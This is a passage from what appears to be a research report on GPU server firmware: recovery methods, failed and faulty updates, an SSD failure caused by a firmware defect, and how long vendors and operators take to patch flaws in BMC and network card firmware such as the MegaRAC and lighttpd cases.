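Falling back to the other slot takes almost no effort, but it can fail. NVIDIA describes a GB200 fault in which the main processors try to start from their second copy of the BIOS because the first is corrupt. With an earlier BIOS version, one processor resets successfully and the other fails because of a conflict over access to the flash memory. NVIDIA's workaround is to make sure the first copy is good, which avoids the fallback but doesn't fix the fault in it.

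If the BMC still works, the administrator can send the image again. In an H100 example, an update to the BMC's ERoT stopped at 98%, and NVIDIA recommends a retry. On a GB200 tray, however, the GPUs can't take new firmware until the BIOS has reached a late stage of booting, so an operator has to repair a broken BIOS first.

An unresponsive BMC may only need a restart. NVIDIA reports that the network link of a GB300's BMC fails to come up in fewer than 0.01% of cases. The administrator can fix this by restarting the BMC from the server's operating system. A GB200 tray's BMC sometimes fails to turn the server back on after a power cycle, which the administrator can fix by sending the power-on command again.

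#### Recovery images and the OCP specification

A device that can't run its normal firmware can't accept a normal update either. The Open Compute Project's recovery specification gives the BMC another way in. Joseph (2025), in *Firmware Recovery Protocols*, a proposal to add this method to the open-source BMC software OpenBMC, explains that recovery usually has two stages. With the details that Sampath gives, it works roughly like this:

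1. The BMC identifies the device and reads its status.
2. If necessary, the BMC tells the device to enter recovery mode at the next reset.
3. The BMC writes a small first-stage image into the device's working memory.
4. The device checks the image's signature and boots it.
5. The first-stage firmware accepts the complete firmware through the normal update protocol.

The first stage has to be small because it usually travels over SMBus, a slow management connection. Sampath puts its speed in data centres at 400 kilobits per second or less, so a 200 KB image takes about four seconds and a 16 MB image would take more than five minutes.

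The device reports whether it is waiting for an image, is booting it, or has recovered. It can also report that recovery failed, that the image failed authentication, or that it couldn't enter recovery mode, possibly because an administrator had disabled it. No standard code covers an image that is validly signed but too old, although vendors can define their own. An operator therefore has to ask the vendor whether the recovery path enforces the minimum SVN. Attackers exploited a lack of such enforcement on AMD's Milan processors.

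CHIPS Alliance's *Recovery flow* describes hardware that follows a draft of version 1.1 and usually receives the image from the BMC. But not all GPU servers have working recovery paths. In its GB200 release notes, NVIDIA lists recovery of the NVSwitches' ERoTs as not working and refers operators to the normal update method.

In NIST's more general guidelines, Regenscheid asks for platforms that can prevent and detect unauthorized changes and recover from attacks "rapidly and securely". Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, which refers readers to the guidelines for details, describes a known good image stored apart from the main one. The stored image can be a limited version that only starts an update, and only authorized staff should be able to trigger it.

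The guidelines cover recovering critical data as well as code. This matters because a device can have the right firmware and still not be ready for work. On the GB300, for example, a BMC update resets some fan and leak detection settings, including whether the server shuts down when it detects a coolant leak. The operator has to check and restore these settings after every BMC update.

#### Network cards and DPUs

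A network card with corrupt firmware may disappear from the server. NVIDIA's *Booting HCA Device in Livefish Mode* explains how to start such a card without loading its firmware, so that an administrator can write a new image to its flash memory. To force this mode, a technician turns the server off, connects two pins on the card with a jumper and turns the server back on. Some boards don't have these pins. After the repair, the technician has to turn the server off again to remove the jumper.

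These instructions don't cover signatures. Secure firmware on ConnectX cards normally checks new images, but it isn't running in this mode, so protection depends on whether permanent code in the card checks the new image at the next boot.

BlueField DPUs have a better option called RShim, an interface through which another computer can send the DPU a complete boot image. On DPUs that have a BMC, NVIDIA connects RShim to it internally, so an administrator can use RShim over the network. The host server can also use RShim, but NVIDIA's *Installation for DPU Mode* requires administrators to turn off the host's access after installation to protect the DPU from a compromised host.

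RShim can recover a DPU without weakening Secure Boot. NVIDIA requires that nobody be able to interrupt or bypass the root of trust when a DPU boots this way. NVIDIA's *Security* guide covers DPUs that can't boot because a Microsoft certificate is missing or corrupt, which could become more common with the change to the 2023 certificate. The administrator prepares a stored backup, called a golden image, that includes the certificate, then sends it through RShim with Secure Boot still on.

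Users' posts on NVIDIA's forum show how these methods can fail. Each describes one card, and nobody has confirmed the causes.

- In *BlueField-3 stuck at PSC BL1 START / HW watchdog disabled*, RShim stalled after a few kilobytes, the normal flash tool reported that memory was unavailable, and the golden image script stopped because the card's slot wasn't in reset. NVIDIA told the user to open a support case.
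- In *BlueField-3 DPU BMC Unusable After Failed BFB Update*, the user saw no errors during an installation, but the log showed that four parts had failed. Two of these were the golden images, so the same fault had stopped the update of the card's recovery copies. NVIDIA suggested removing and reinserting the card.
- In *Need help rescuing a BlueField-2/BF2-BMC*, a failed installation left the DPU without a working operating system, and the host server restarted repeatedly because it couldn't get past the card. The user moved the card to another host and reinstalled the software, but the DPU's BMC still didn't work properly.

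The last case is a warning for GPU fleets, because one bad DPU can take eight working GPUs offline.

#### Programmers and new boards

If a card doesn't respond even in recovery mode, a technician can connect a separate programming device. According to NVIDIA's *flint/mlxburn Limitations*, writing firmware through its MTUSB-1 adapter can take up to 45 minutes. Skipping verification is faster, but the technician then can't tell whether the image was written correctly until the card starts.

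A technician can also attach a programmer directly to a flash chip on a motherboard, as attackers did in the AMD experiments. This bypasses any checks made during an update. An ERoT should still refuse a bad image at boot, but a component without a boot check would run whatever the chip contains.

Operators usually can't replace the flash chip itself in a data centre, according to Sampath, so the next step is a new board. The operator pays for the board and loses the node's computing time while waiting for it. The operator also needs to check the new board's firmware before returning the node to work.

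### Dell's notices on failed GPU updates

Dell has published several notices about updates that failed without destroying anything. One covers updates to the H100's ERoT on the PowerEdge XE8640 server. The installer runs on the server's operating system and needs direct access to the GPU hardware. With Secure Boot on, the Linux kernel blocks that access and the update fails. Dell tells administrators to turn Secure Boot off in the BIOS, update the ERoT and turn Secure Boot back on.

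This is easy on one server, but 1,000 servers need at least 2,000 changes to BIOS settings, each with a restart. Until its second change, a server could load unsigned software at startup, and a firmware version check wouldn't reveal that the change had been missed. The ERoT's own signature check shouldn't be affected, because it doesn't rely on the BIOS.

For the H100 baseboard updates described earlier, which failed on servers that were off, Dell tells administrators to turn the server on and try again.

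Another notice, republished by the bug-notice service BugZero, concerns the reset after a GPU tray update. Administrators who used a virtual power cycle that Dell had recommended could find two NVSwitches and an NVLink management card still running old firmware. Dell traced the fault to a limitation in iDRAC, its BMC. The remedy for an update that has already failed is to repeat it, then either use a different Redfish command that removes power more completely or unplug the server.

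A fourth notice describes a fault in the firmware already installed on BlueField-3 cards. The cards sometimes disappeared from Dell servers because their PCIe connection failed to start. The sample log in BugZero's copy of the notice shows the same card missing on three dates between May and July 2025, so it must have worked again in between. NVIDIA fixed the fault in firmware 32.46.3048, released that August. Dell tells its support staff to try a full power cycle before sending a replacement, because otherwise they could replace a good card and record a firmware fault as a hardware failure.

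### Withdrawn and faulty releases

Documented withdrawals of GPU server firmware are hard to find. The closest case is a recovery package in NVIDIA's GB200 release 1.3.2, from January 2026. GPUs could reject the package because it failed an integrity check. The check ran before installation, so affected GPUs kept their previous firmware. NVIDIA didn't withdraw the whole release, but it recommends using the standard package instead and supplies a corrected recovery package on request.

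Nothing broke in this case, but operators normally use a recovery package only after something else has gone wrong. Testing each package on a spare tray would let them find a faulty one before they need it.

Some bad releases install without errors but cause problems afterwards. After an update to BIOS 2.14.1 on Dell's R7525 server, virtual machines with NVIDIA A40 or L40 GPUs could fail to start. Dell attributes this to code from AMD and notes that the same virtual machines worked with the old BIOS. Operators could work around a fault like this temporarily by going back to the old BIOS, if the server allows it.

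Vendors are making firmware rollback harder for some components. Starting with the July 2026 packages for the H100 and B200, NVIDIA no longer supports rolling back the PCIe retimers' firmware. NVIDIA says the rollback fails even if the older package contains the same retimer version, so an operator who downgrades the motherboard tray should expect an error. Supermicro says it doesn't support downgrades for one recent BMC release because of security updates, and asks customers with a business need to downgrade to contact support.

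### Drives that failed because nobody updated them

The clearest case of firmware destroying hardware involved a defect that needed no action by operators to take effect. In November 2019, a supplier told HPE that certain solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. In a bulletin dated November 19, HPE urged customers to install firmware HPD8 immediately. StorageNewsletter's *HPE Firmware to Fix SSD Failure* (2019) reprints the bulletin.

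HPE doesn't explain the number, but 32,768 is $2^{15}$, one more than a signed 16-bit counter can hold, so a counter overflow is a likely cause.

According to a copy of the bulletin on BugZero, neither the drive nor its data could be recovered after the failure. Drives that entered service together would also fail at nearly the same time. Operators normally protect data by storing copies on more than one drive, but this doesn't help if all those drives fail together.

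In February 2020, HPE learned of a similar fault that destroyed other drives after 40,000 hours. HPE estimated in its remediation guide that most of these drives would not start failing until October 2020, which left about eight months, enough for a 90-day rollout. It also warned that the fixes for the two faults were not interchangeable, so an operator with both kinds of drive had to match each one to the right firmware.

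Some operators apparently did not install the fix. On July 8, 2022, Hacker News lost both drives in its main server and, a few hours later, both drives in its standby server. LowEndBox reports an outage of about eight hours. The Stack, citing users' posts, links the outage to the 40,000-hour fault. If that is right, the fix had been available for about two years when the drives failed.

GPU fleets are vulnerable to this kind of failure because operators install thousands of identical servers at about the same time and run them continuously. If the 2,048-node fleet from the cost estimates entered service evenly over 30 days and all 20,480 of its drives had the same fault, about 680 drives would fail every day for a month.

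Newer equipment has had milder drive faults. NVIDIA's *NVLink Switch SSD Firmware Update Customer Guide* describes a rare fault that makes a switch's system drive stop responding while network traffic continues. The sample log shows a timeout almost 32 days (2,729,682 seconds) after the switch started. NVIDIA supplies a firmware fix through the switch's normal update method.

### How the risk of failure affects practice

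Testing on a few nodes first limits the damage from a bad release, but a small group can easily miss a rare fault. If a release disables a fraction $p$ of nodes at random, a test on $n$ nodes reveals at least one failure with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a test group of 38 nodes, an operator has an 86% chance of seeing a fault that disables 5% of nodes, but a 32% chance of seeing one that disables 1%. A 95% chance of seeing the 1% fault would require 299 nodes. The group should include every hardware variant, since a fault may affect only one supplier's drives or one type of GPU. Even with a large group, an operator can't detect a fault like HPE's in a few weeks.

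Other precautions reduce the chance of a mistake. NVIDIA recommends a dry run before updates to its GB200 and GB300 racks. AMD strongly recommends running its accelerator update tool from the server's console, so that a lost network connection can't interrupt the update. Spare nodes and parts on site help most with failures that need a technician, because the training job can continue while the technician works on the faulty machine.

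Rare faults are also almost certain to appear somewhere in a large fleet. NVIDIA publishes few failure rates, but it reports that GPU resets on the GB200 fail to complete about once in 17,000 attempts. If an operator reset every GPU in 228 racks once, about one reset would fail. A second reset fixes the problem, but a person or software has to detect the failure first.

These risks give operators a reason to leave working nodes alone. CoreWeave documents no separate procedure for updating healthy nodes, which is consistent with such caution but doesn't prove that it avoids these updates. Waiting is often sensible when a release has no relevant fixes. For a fault with a known deadline, such as HPE's, the operator can use the drives' operating hours to calculate the last safe date for starting the rollout.

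## Surveys and disclosure timelines of unpatched firmware

The HPE drive fault had a known deadline, but a security flaw doesn't, because operators can't tell when attackers will start to use it. Evidence on how long such flaws stay unpatched comes mostly from dated notices and internet scans. A notice shows when a company announced a fix, but rarely when operators installed it. A scan finds only devices that respond over the public internet.

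### The MegaRAC flaw

The best-documented case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to server makers. An attacker who can reach the BMC's Redfish interface can skip the login and create an administrator account.

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* announced the flaw in March 2025. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security tools, confirmed it on the HPE Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server, and on an ASUS server. It also found the vulnerable code in an ASRock Rack device but didn't run it. The company expected more models to be affected because over a dozen manufacturers build on AMI's code. Its researchers found the flaw while following up a similar one from 2023, which AMI had fixed. They couldn't tell whether that fix was incomplete or a later change had caused the new flaw.

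Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) dates the disclosure of the MegaRAC flaw to March 11, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) records that HPE published its own notice that day. itwbennett's post *Vendors Slowly Patch Critical MegaRAC Flaw* quotes a Network World article on Lenovo and ASUS. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) later added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and NVD's *CVE-2024-54085* gives the deadline that followed.

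| Date in 2025 | Event | Days from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | Date on HPE's fixed firmware, 1.19 | −41 |
| March 11 | AMI's flaw becomes public, and HPE announces its fix | 0 |
| March 12–28 | Dates on ASUS's fixes for four motherboards | 1–17 |
| April 17 | Lenovo releases its patch | 37 |
| April 25 | GIGABYTE lists its fixed versions | 45 |
| June 25 | CISA confirms that attackers are using the flaw | 106 |
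| July 16 | Deadline for US federal agencies | 127 |

Firmware files aren't always available to customers on the date they carry. ASUS's files carried March dates but appeared on its site only in late April. The January date for HPE comes from Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025), but Eclypsium still described version 1.17 as HPE's latest in its post. HPE may therefore have built the fix in January and held it back until AMI was ready to announce the flaw.

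The start of the timeline is also uncertain. Eclypsium doesn't say when it discovered the flaw, although the newest vulnerable version it cites is from August 27, 2024. Exploitation began no later than CISA's date and may have started weeks earlier.

None of these notices covers the last two steps, in which operators install the fix and then raise the minimum version. GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists a fixed version for each of four product groups but doesn't mention blocking older versions, so a rollback may still be possible.

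Meta's 90-day target for firmware gives a rough idea of how long the missing installation step takes. An operator of Lenovo servers who started a steady 90-day rollout on April 17 would have finished on July 16, the same day as the federal deadline. When CISA confirmed the attacks on June 25, about 23% of the operator's nodes would still have had the flaw, or 478 in a fleet of 2,048.

### Six years in BMC firmware

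The second case lasted much longer because the people who needed the fix didn't know about it. Lighttpd is a small open-source web server that many BMCs use for their management pages. Its developers fixed a memory flaw in August 2018, and researchers at the security company VDOO described it publicly that November, but nobody requested a CVE number. CERT Coordination Center's *Use-after-free vulnerability in lighttpd version 1.4.50 and earlier* (2024) explains that many organisations rely on these numbers to decide what to patch.

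AMI's developers kept the old lighttpd in MegaRAC, and server makers passed it on to their customers. Binarly's *How an Old Bug in Lighttpd Gained New Life in AMI BMC* (2024) reports that the company's researchers found it in April 2024 in the latest BMC firmware for an Intel server, the M70KLP. Intel launched that server a few years after lighttpd's developers fixed the flaw, so its copy of lighttpd was already outdated at launch. The researchers then found the same code in three Lenovo models. Both Intel and Lenovo declined to fix it because support for those products had recently ended. Techzine's *Servers Intel and Lenovo vulnerable for years* reports that Binarly also named Supermicro as affected.

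The lighttpd flaw got a CVE number in June 2024, almost six years after the fix. AMI has since published an advisory for its customers, but the unsupported Intel and Lenovo servers will remain vulnerable.

The flaw is fairly mild. An attacker can use it to crash the web server or read small pieces of its memory. Binarly argues that the leaked addresses could help with a more serious attack. Lighttpd's developers replied that an attacker would have to guess the memory's contents exactly, and that these were unlikely to be sensitive. The case is therefore better evidence of how slowly fixes move through the supply chain than of danger to any particular server. A serious flaw without a CVE number could spread in the same way.

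### NVIDIA's network cards in Dell's servers

The supply chain can also be slow after a CVE is public. On September 2, 2025, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced several flaws in its networking products, including CVE-2025-23262, which could let someone change a ConnectX card's configuration without permission. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) reproduces the list of fixed versions, which gives 45.1020 for current cards.

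NVIDIA (2025) had released the fixed firmware for the ConnectX-7, version 28.45.1020, in May, several months before the flaw was disclosed, so operators who install every release already had the fix. Owners of the much older ConnectX-4 learned of the flaw in early September but had to wait until the end of the month for new firmware.

Dell published *DSA-2026-119* (2026), its notice for PowerEdge servers, on February 26, 177 days after NVIDIA's bulletin and about nine months after the first fixed release. The notice covers the XE9680, which holds eight GPUs, and the XE9712, which is part of a GB200 rack. Dell added the fix for the older ConnectX-5 two weeks later.

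Two other cases suggest that this wasn't a single lapse. NVIDIA announced CVE-2025-23299, which could allow code execution through the cards' management interface, in another bulletin on October 21, 2025. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) followed 133 days later. Dell's *DSA-2026-108* (2026), which covers a July 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's host networking software, appeared the next February, though that software is a driver package and much easier to update than firmware.

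Dell may have offered the new firmware well before it published these notices. Both of its ConnectX notices list 28.46.3048 as the fixed version for the ConnectX-7, and that number matches a BlueField release from August 2025. If so, operators who install firmware as soon as Dell posts it could have been safe months earlier than those who wait for a security notice before scheduling downtime.

For that second operator, a simple estimate of the average node's exposure after disclosure is

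$$E = D + \frac{L}{2}$$

where $D$ is the delay until the server maker's notice and $L$ is the length of the operator's rollout. With a steady 90-day rollout:

| Flaw and server maker | Delay until notice, in days | Average exposure, in days | Exposure of the last node, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRAC, HPE | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| MegaRAC, Lenovo | 37 | 82 | 127 |
| MegaRAC, GIGABYTE | 45 | 90 | 135 |
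| CVE-2025-23299, Dell | 133 | 178 | 223 |
| CVE-2025-23262, Dell | 177 | 222 | 267 |

In both Dell cases, the operator controls less than half of the total delay. Cutting the rollout from 90 days to 30 would reduce average exposure to CVE-2025-23262 by only 30 days, from 222 to 192. Acting on NVIDIA's bulletin instead of Dell's could save up to 177 days, if the operator can safely install NVIDIA's firmware on a Dell card.

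### What internet scans count

Scans are the only outside measurements of how many BMCs might be vulnerable. A scanning company sends requests to public internet addresses, records which ones respond, and tries to identify the software they run.

| Who searched | When | Method | Devices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclypsium | March 2025 | Search of Shodan, a database of internet-connected devices | About 1,000 that might have the MegaRAC flaw |
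| Censys | July 2, 2025 | Certificates that AMI appears to have issued | 4,110 that probably run MegaRAC |
| Binarly | April 2024 | Its own data; method not described | More than 2,000 with the lighttpd flaw |

The last figure comes from *BMC flaw left unchecked for 6 years hits Intel and Lenovo servers*, which quotes Binarly.

The counts of 1,000 and 4,110, four months apart, don't show how exposure to the MegaRAC flaw changed, because the two companies searched different databases in different ways. Neither figure is a count of unpatched BMCs. Censys couldn't see the firmware version, so its total includes any BMC whose owner had already installed the fix. Censys advised treating every device with a visible Redfish interface as potentially vulnerable, which is sensible for the owner but doesn't help estimate the share of BMCs with old firmware.

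Scans also miss most large GPU clusters, because their operators normally keep BMCs on a separate management network with no route from the internet. Cloudflare, for example, says that each of its management networks is reachable only from inside its own data centre, so a scan would find none of its BMCs, patched or not. Censys' total can therefore omit a company's 2,048 well-isolated GPU servers while including a small business's one badly configured server.

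The devices that scans do find are probably also a poor sample because an administrator who leaves a BMC open to the internet may be careless about updates too. If so, a survey of exposed devices would overstate how much old firmware a professional operator has. But an operator who trusts an isolated network might feel less pressure to patch, which would make the survey err in the other direction.

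A proper survey would record the firmware versions installed in many fleets on the same date. Cloudflare did a small part of this when it checked a subset of its servers for a set of BMC flaws. It found vulnerable firmware on only some of them, but it gives no numbers. Meta's network card figures are still the closest to a measured installation curve, and they come from general-purpose servers.

### Testing the explanations for delay

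#### Before the operator can act

The dated cases support the view that waiting for the server maker is a major cause of delay. AMI's customers received the same fix and took between zero and at least 45 days to announce their own versions. Each maker has to merge AMI's code into its own firmware and test it on several boards. NVIDIA has had to wait like this too. When researchers found flaws in the AMI-based BMC firmware of its DGX servers, NVIDIA had fixes for the DGX-1 and DGX-2, but SecurityWeek reported that the DGX A100 would get one only in the second quarter of 2021.

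Firmware for one server can also come from several sources. Dell supplies updates for ConnectX cards but refers owners of BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 DPUs to NVIDIA. An operator who relies only on Dell's notices could patch the network cards and leave the DPUs in the same servers unpatched.

Firmware recipes can delay a fix when the rest of the combination isn't ready. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* (2026) state that the June 2026 release isn't intended for "GB/B customers", presumably those with Grace Blackwell and Blackwell systems, who should use the package designated for them. However, the March 2026 recipe for GB200 racks specified ConnectX-7 firmware newer than 28.46.3048, so operators who followed it should have received the fix for CVE-2025-23299 at about the same time as Dell's notice. Recipes do slow some updates, but they don't seem to have caused the longest delay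 in this case.

When no fix ever arrives, as with lighttpd, the reason is that the vendor has ended support. This matters less for current GPU fleets, whose servers are mostly new. It will matter more as operators keep older GPUs for less demanding work, because a server's BMC may lose support while its GPUs are still profitable.

#### Access to the update

Some owners know that their firmware is old and still can't update it. In *VBIOS update on H100 (Intel TDX + H100)*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, one H100 owner had VBIOS 96.00.30, which was too old for confidential computing. A reply advised the owner to contact the company that sold the GPU. The owner tried update tools from HPE and Dell, but neither worked, and HPE's tool reported that it wasn't built for this device. When another owner with the same version later joined the thread, the first still hadn't solved the problem.

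This thread is also the best direct evidence here that an owner feared a failed update. The owner called a VBIOS update "quite risky, especially for expensive hardware like the H100", but still tried two tools after being told that it is safe with the proper ones, so the lack of a suitable package delayed the update more than fear did. Both owners had a few GPUs and no obvious support contact, which a large operator would usually have.

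Support contracts could have a similar effect, because NVIDIA distributes DGX firmware through its enterprise support portal. An owner who buys a used server or lets a contract lapse might not have access. But none of the dated cases shows this happening, and GIGABYTE offers its BMC fixes on ordinary product pages. The explanation is plausible for small owners, but there is little evidence that it applies to large fleets.

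Tenants have the least control, since their exposure usually depends on when the provider patches. They can also be exposed by a previous tenant. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes the company's 2019 demonstration that an attacker could rent a bare-metal cloud server and plant malicious BMC firmware that would remain there for the next customer.

#### Unclear notices and poor inventories

Operators can't tell how urgent a security fix is if the release notes don't describe the flaw. NVIDIA recommended ConnectX-7 firmware 28.46.3048 and described it as containing "security hardening enhancements", but its notes didn't name a flaw. Dell later identified this version as the first one safe from CVE-2025-23299, a vulnerability that might let an attacker run code.

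A detailed release note can help attackers find a flaw, so a vendor may prefer to keep the note vague and name the flaw once many customers have installed the fix. This works only if customers install releases without being told why. Operators who skip releases to limit downtime, as seems sensible from the cost estimates, are the most likely to still be running vulnerable firmware when the flaw is disclosed.

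Other notices are confusing by accident:

- NVIDIA's list gives 45.1020 as a fixed version for CVE-2025-23262, but Dell counts every ConnectX-7 below 28.46.3048 as affected. A card with 28.45.1020 is safe according to one company and vulnerable according to the other.
- AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*, a summary by a South Korean security company, lists BlueField version 45.1020 as both affected and fixed.
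- CERT's page on lighttpd shows Intel as "Not Affected", because the only vulnerable product is out of support. CERT's own note underneath corrects this.
- In the change log for the DGX H100, NVIDIA refers to a security bulletin for only one of three BMC releases. The other two entries name no flaws, which might mean that there were none to fix.

Some owners don't see the notice. In a 2026 forum thread titled *Security Bulletin*, an owner of NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop machine, had found a bulletin by chance and was surprised that nobody had posted it there. NVIDIA replied that it doesn't automatically repost bulletins to the forum. Missed notices explain unpatched firmware better among individual owners than in large fleets, whose operators should have someone reading the official page.

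Poor inventory tracking is a better-supported explanation, and it affects vendors as well as operators. Lighttpd stayed in BMC firmware because companies didn't track which version of each open-source component they shipped. Cloudflare had to ask the manufacturer Quanta whether the firmware in some of its servers contained the fixes, because a BMC's version number doesn't show what the image contains. New purchases can also add vulnerable servers to a fully patched fleet, because new equipment "is almost always shipped with old firmware versions", according to Eclypsium.

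#### Downtime

Eclypsium says patching the MegaRAC flaw requires taking devices out of service. The need for downtime can explain why an operator waits days or weeks for a job to end, and perhaps why a rollout takes 90 days. It doesn't explain the months before Dell's notices or the years before lighttpd's CVE number, when operators had no update to schedule. Downtime is also a weaker reason to delay a BMC fix than most other firmware updates, because the BMC can restart without the rest of the server.

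### When waiting is reasonable

The best argument for a slow patching schedule is that many firmware flaws are hard to reach. An outside attacker first has to get into the data centre's network, then into its management network, and often needs an administrator's password as well. If the operator has separated these networks properly, an urgent rollout may lose a lot of training time to fix a flaw that nobody can reach.

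The history of attacks gives this argument some support. Researchers have reported serious BMC flaws since at least 2019, but according to Eclypsium, CVE-2024-54085 was the first that CISA listed as exploited. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* found no reports of attacks on the flaws in NVIDIA's September 2025 bulletins. An absence of reports is weak evidence that firmware hasn't been attacked, though, because security software runs on the operating system and can't easily see an attacker inside a BMC.

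Severity scores are little help in deciding how much isolation is worth. Eclypsium rated the MegaRAC flaw 10.0 out of 10 for a BMC on the open internet and 9.6 for one reachable only from a neighbouring network, even though far fewer people could attack the second.

However, an attacker can sometimes reach a BMC without the management network, through the internal link between the BMC and the server's operating system. Eclypsium says an attacker can exploit the MegaRAC flaw through this link. Someone who takes over one training node could therefore try to take over its BMC, and may then be able to send commands to every other BMC on the same management segment. This means an attack can spread between servers even if the management network is closed to outsiders.

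Users can reach some flaws in GPU firmware even more directly. In March 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) relayed an NVIDIA bulletin on two flaws in eight-GPU Hopper boards: the HMC flaw described earlier and one in the VBIOS. NVIDIA fixed both in version 1.6.0. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025), exploiting the VBIOS flaw requires only "tenant level GPU access", which every customer of a GPU cloud has.

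| Flaw | Access the attacker needs | Possible result | Does an isolated management network help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-54085, MegaRAC | The BMC's network, or the server's internal link to the BMC | Full control of the BMC | Only against the network route |
| CVE-2018-25103, lighttpd | The BMC's web server | Crash or leaked memory | Yes, in most cases |
| CVE-2024-0114, HMC | Administrator rights on the BMC | Administrator rights on the HMC | Yes, by making the first step harder |
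| CVE-2024-0141, VBIOS | Normal use of the GPU as a tenant | GPU stops working properly | No |
| CVE-2025-23256, BlueField | Local access | Changed configuration | Probably not |

The VBIOS flaw can disrupt a GPU but isn't known to expose data. Waiting for the next scheduled update would be reasonable on a cluster with one trusted user, who has no motive to disable their own GPUs. On a shared cluster, an untrusted user could disable a GPU, and losing just one can stop a large synchronous job.

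Operators can also block an attack path without installing a fix for the underlying flaw. BMC firmware 24.07.12 for the DGX H100 added a setting that blocks the operating system's direct access to the BMC's Redfish interface but keeps the BIOS's connection. Combined with firewalls between BMCs, this setting removes much of the danger from a flaw like the one in MegaRAC. The operator has to apply it to every node before relying on it, and it does not protect the VBIOS.

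Operators can therefore reasonably set patch deadlines by who can reach a flaw as well as by its severity score. A flaw that tenants or anyone on the host can reach warrants a fast rollout of the fix. One that requires BMC administrator rights can usually wait for the regular cycle if the operator has verified the isolation.

### Patch deadlines and AI-assisted discovery

The one firm deadline in the MegaRAC case applied to US federal agencies. After CISA listed the flaw on June 25, 2025, they had 21 days to apply the vendor's fix or other mitigations, or to stop using the product if none were available. For a server like Intel's M70KLP, which has an unfixed flaw and no support, stopping use would mean replacing it.

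Twenty-one days is much shorter than a normal firmware rollout. An operator on a steady 90-day cycle would have updated 23% of the fleet by then. In the cost model for 2,048 nodes, a 21-day rolling cycle would take up about 4.5% of capacity while it lasted, compared with 2.2% for a 90-day cycle. An operator who keeps each node out for 48 hours, as CoreWeave does for its full tests, would have at least 9.5% of the fleet out of service at any time during a 21-day cycle. To meet such a deadline, an operator would probably have to shorten the tests or stop the whole fleet once.

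The directive behind the deadline applies to federal agencies, not to private AI companies, although Eclypsium urges everyone to act with the same urgency. CISA also sets a deadline only once it has evidence of attacks, which in this case was 106 days after disclosure. It is unclear whether other regulators, customers' contracts or guidance on protecting model weights set comparable deadlines for private operators to patch GPU firmware.

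New flaws continued to appear in 2026. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Megatron LM) Products March 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) lists a fix for microcontroller firmware on the B300. In July, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-65094, a BlueField-3 flaw that could let an attacker write to memory and run code. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* gives its severity as 9.0. The flaw is in the software that presents a virtual network card to the host, so an intruder on the host may well be able to reach it.

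These bulletins can't show whether AI has helped researchers find more firmware flaws. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists the fixed versions from July but not how the flaws were found. More bulletins could also reflect more products or more researchers. Measuring AI's contribution would require vendors to record how each flaw was found and report the totals over several years.

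The time from disclosure to attack is just as hard to measure, because CISA's catalogue included only one BMC flaw by mid-2025. There is still good reason to expect it to shrink. Eclypsium points out that MegaRAC images aren't encrypted and that writing an attack isn't difficult once someone has located the flaw. An attacker can compare the old and fixed images, find the code that changed and work backwards to the flaw. AI models that can read decompiled code should make this much faster.

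If so, a quiet fix protects operators less than it used to. NVIDIA's fixed ConnectX-7 firmware was available for about nine months before Dell's notice for CVE-2025-23262, and during that time anyone with both the fixed and unfixed versions could have compared them. Operators who wait for the server maker's notice would then give attackers a head start.
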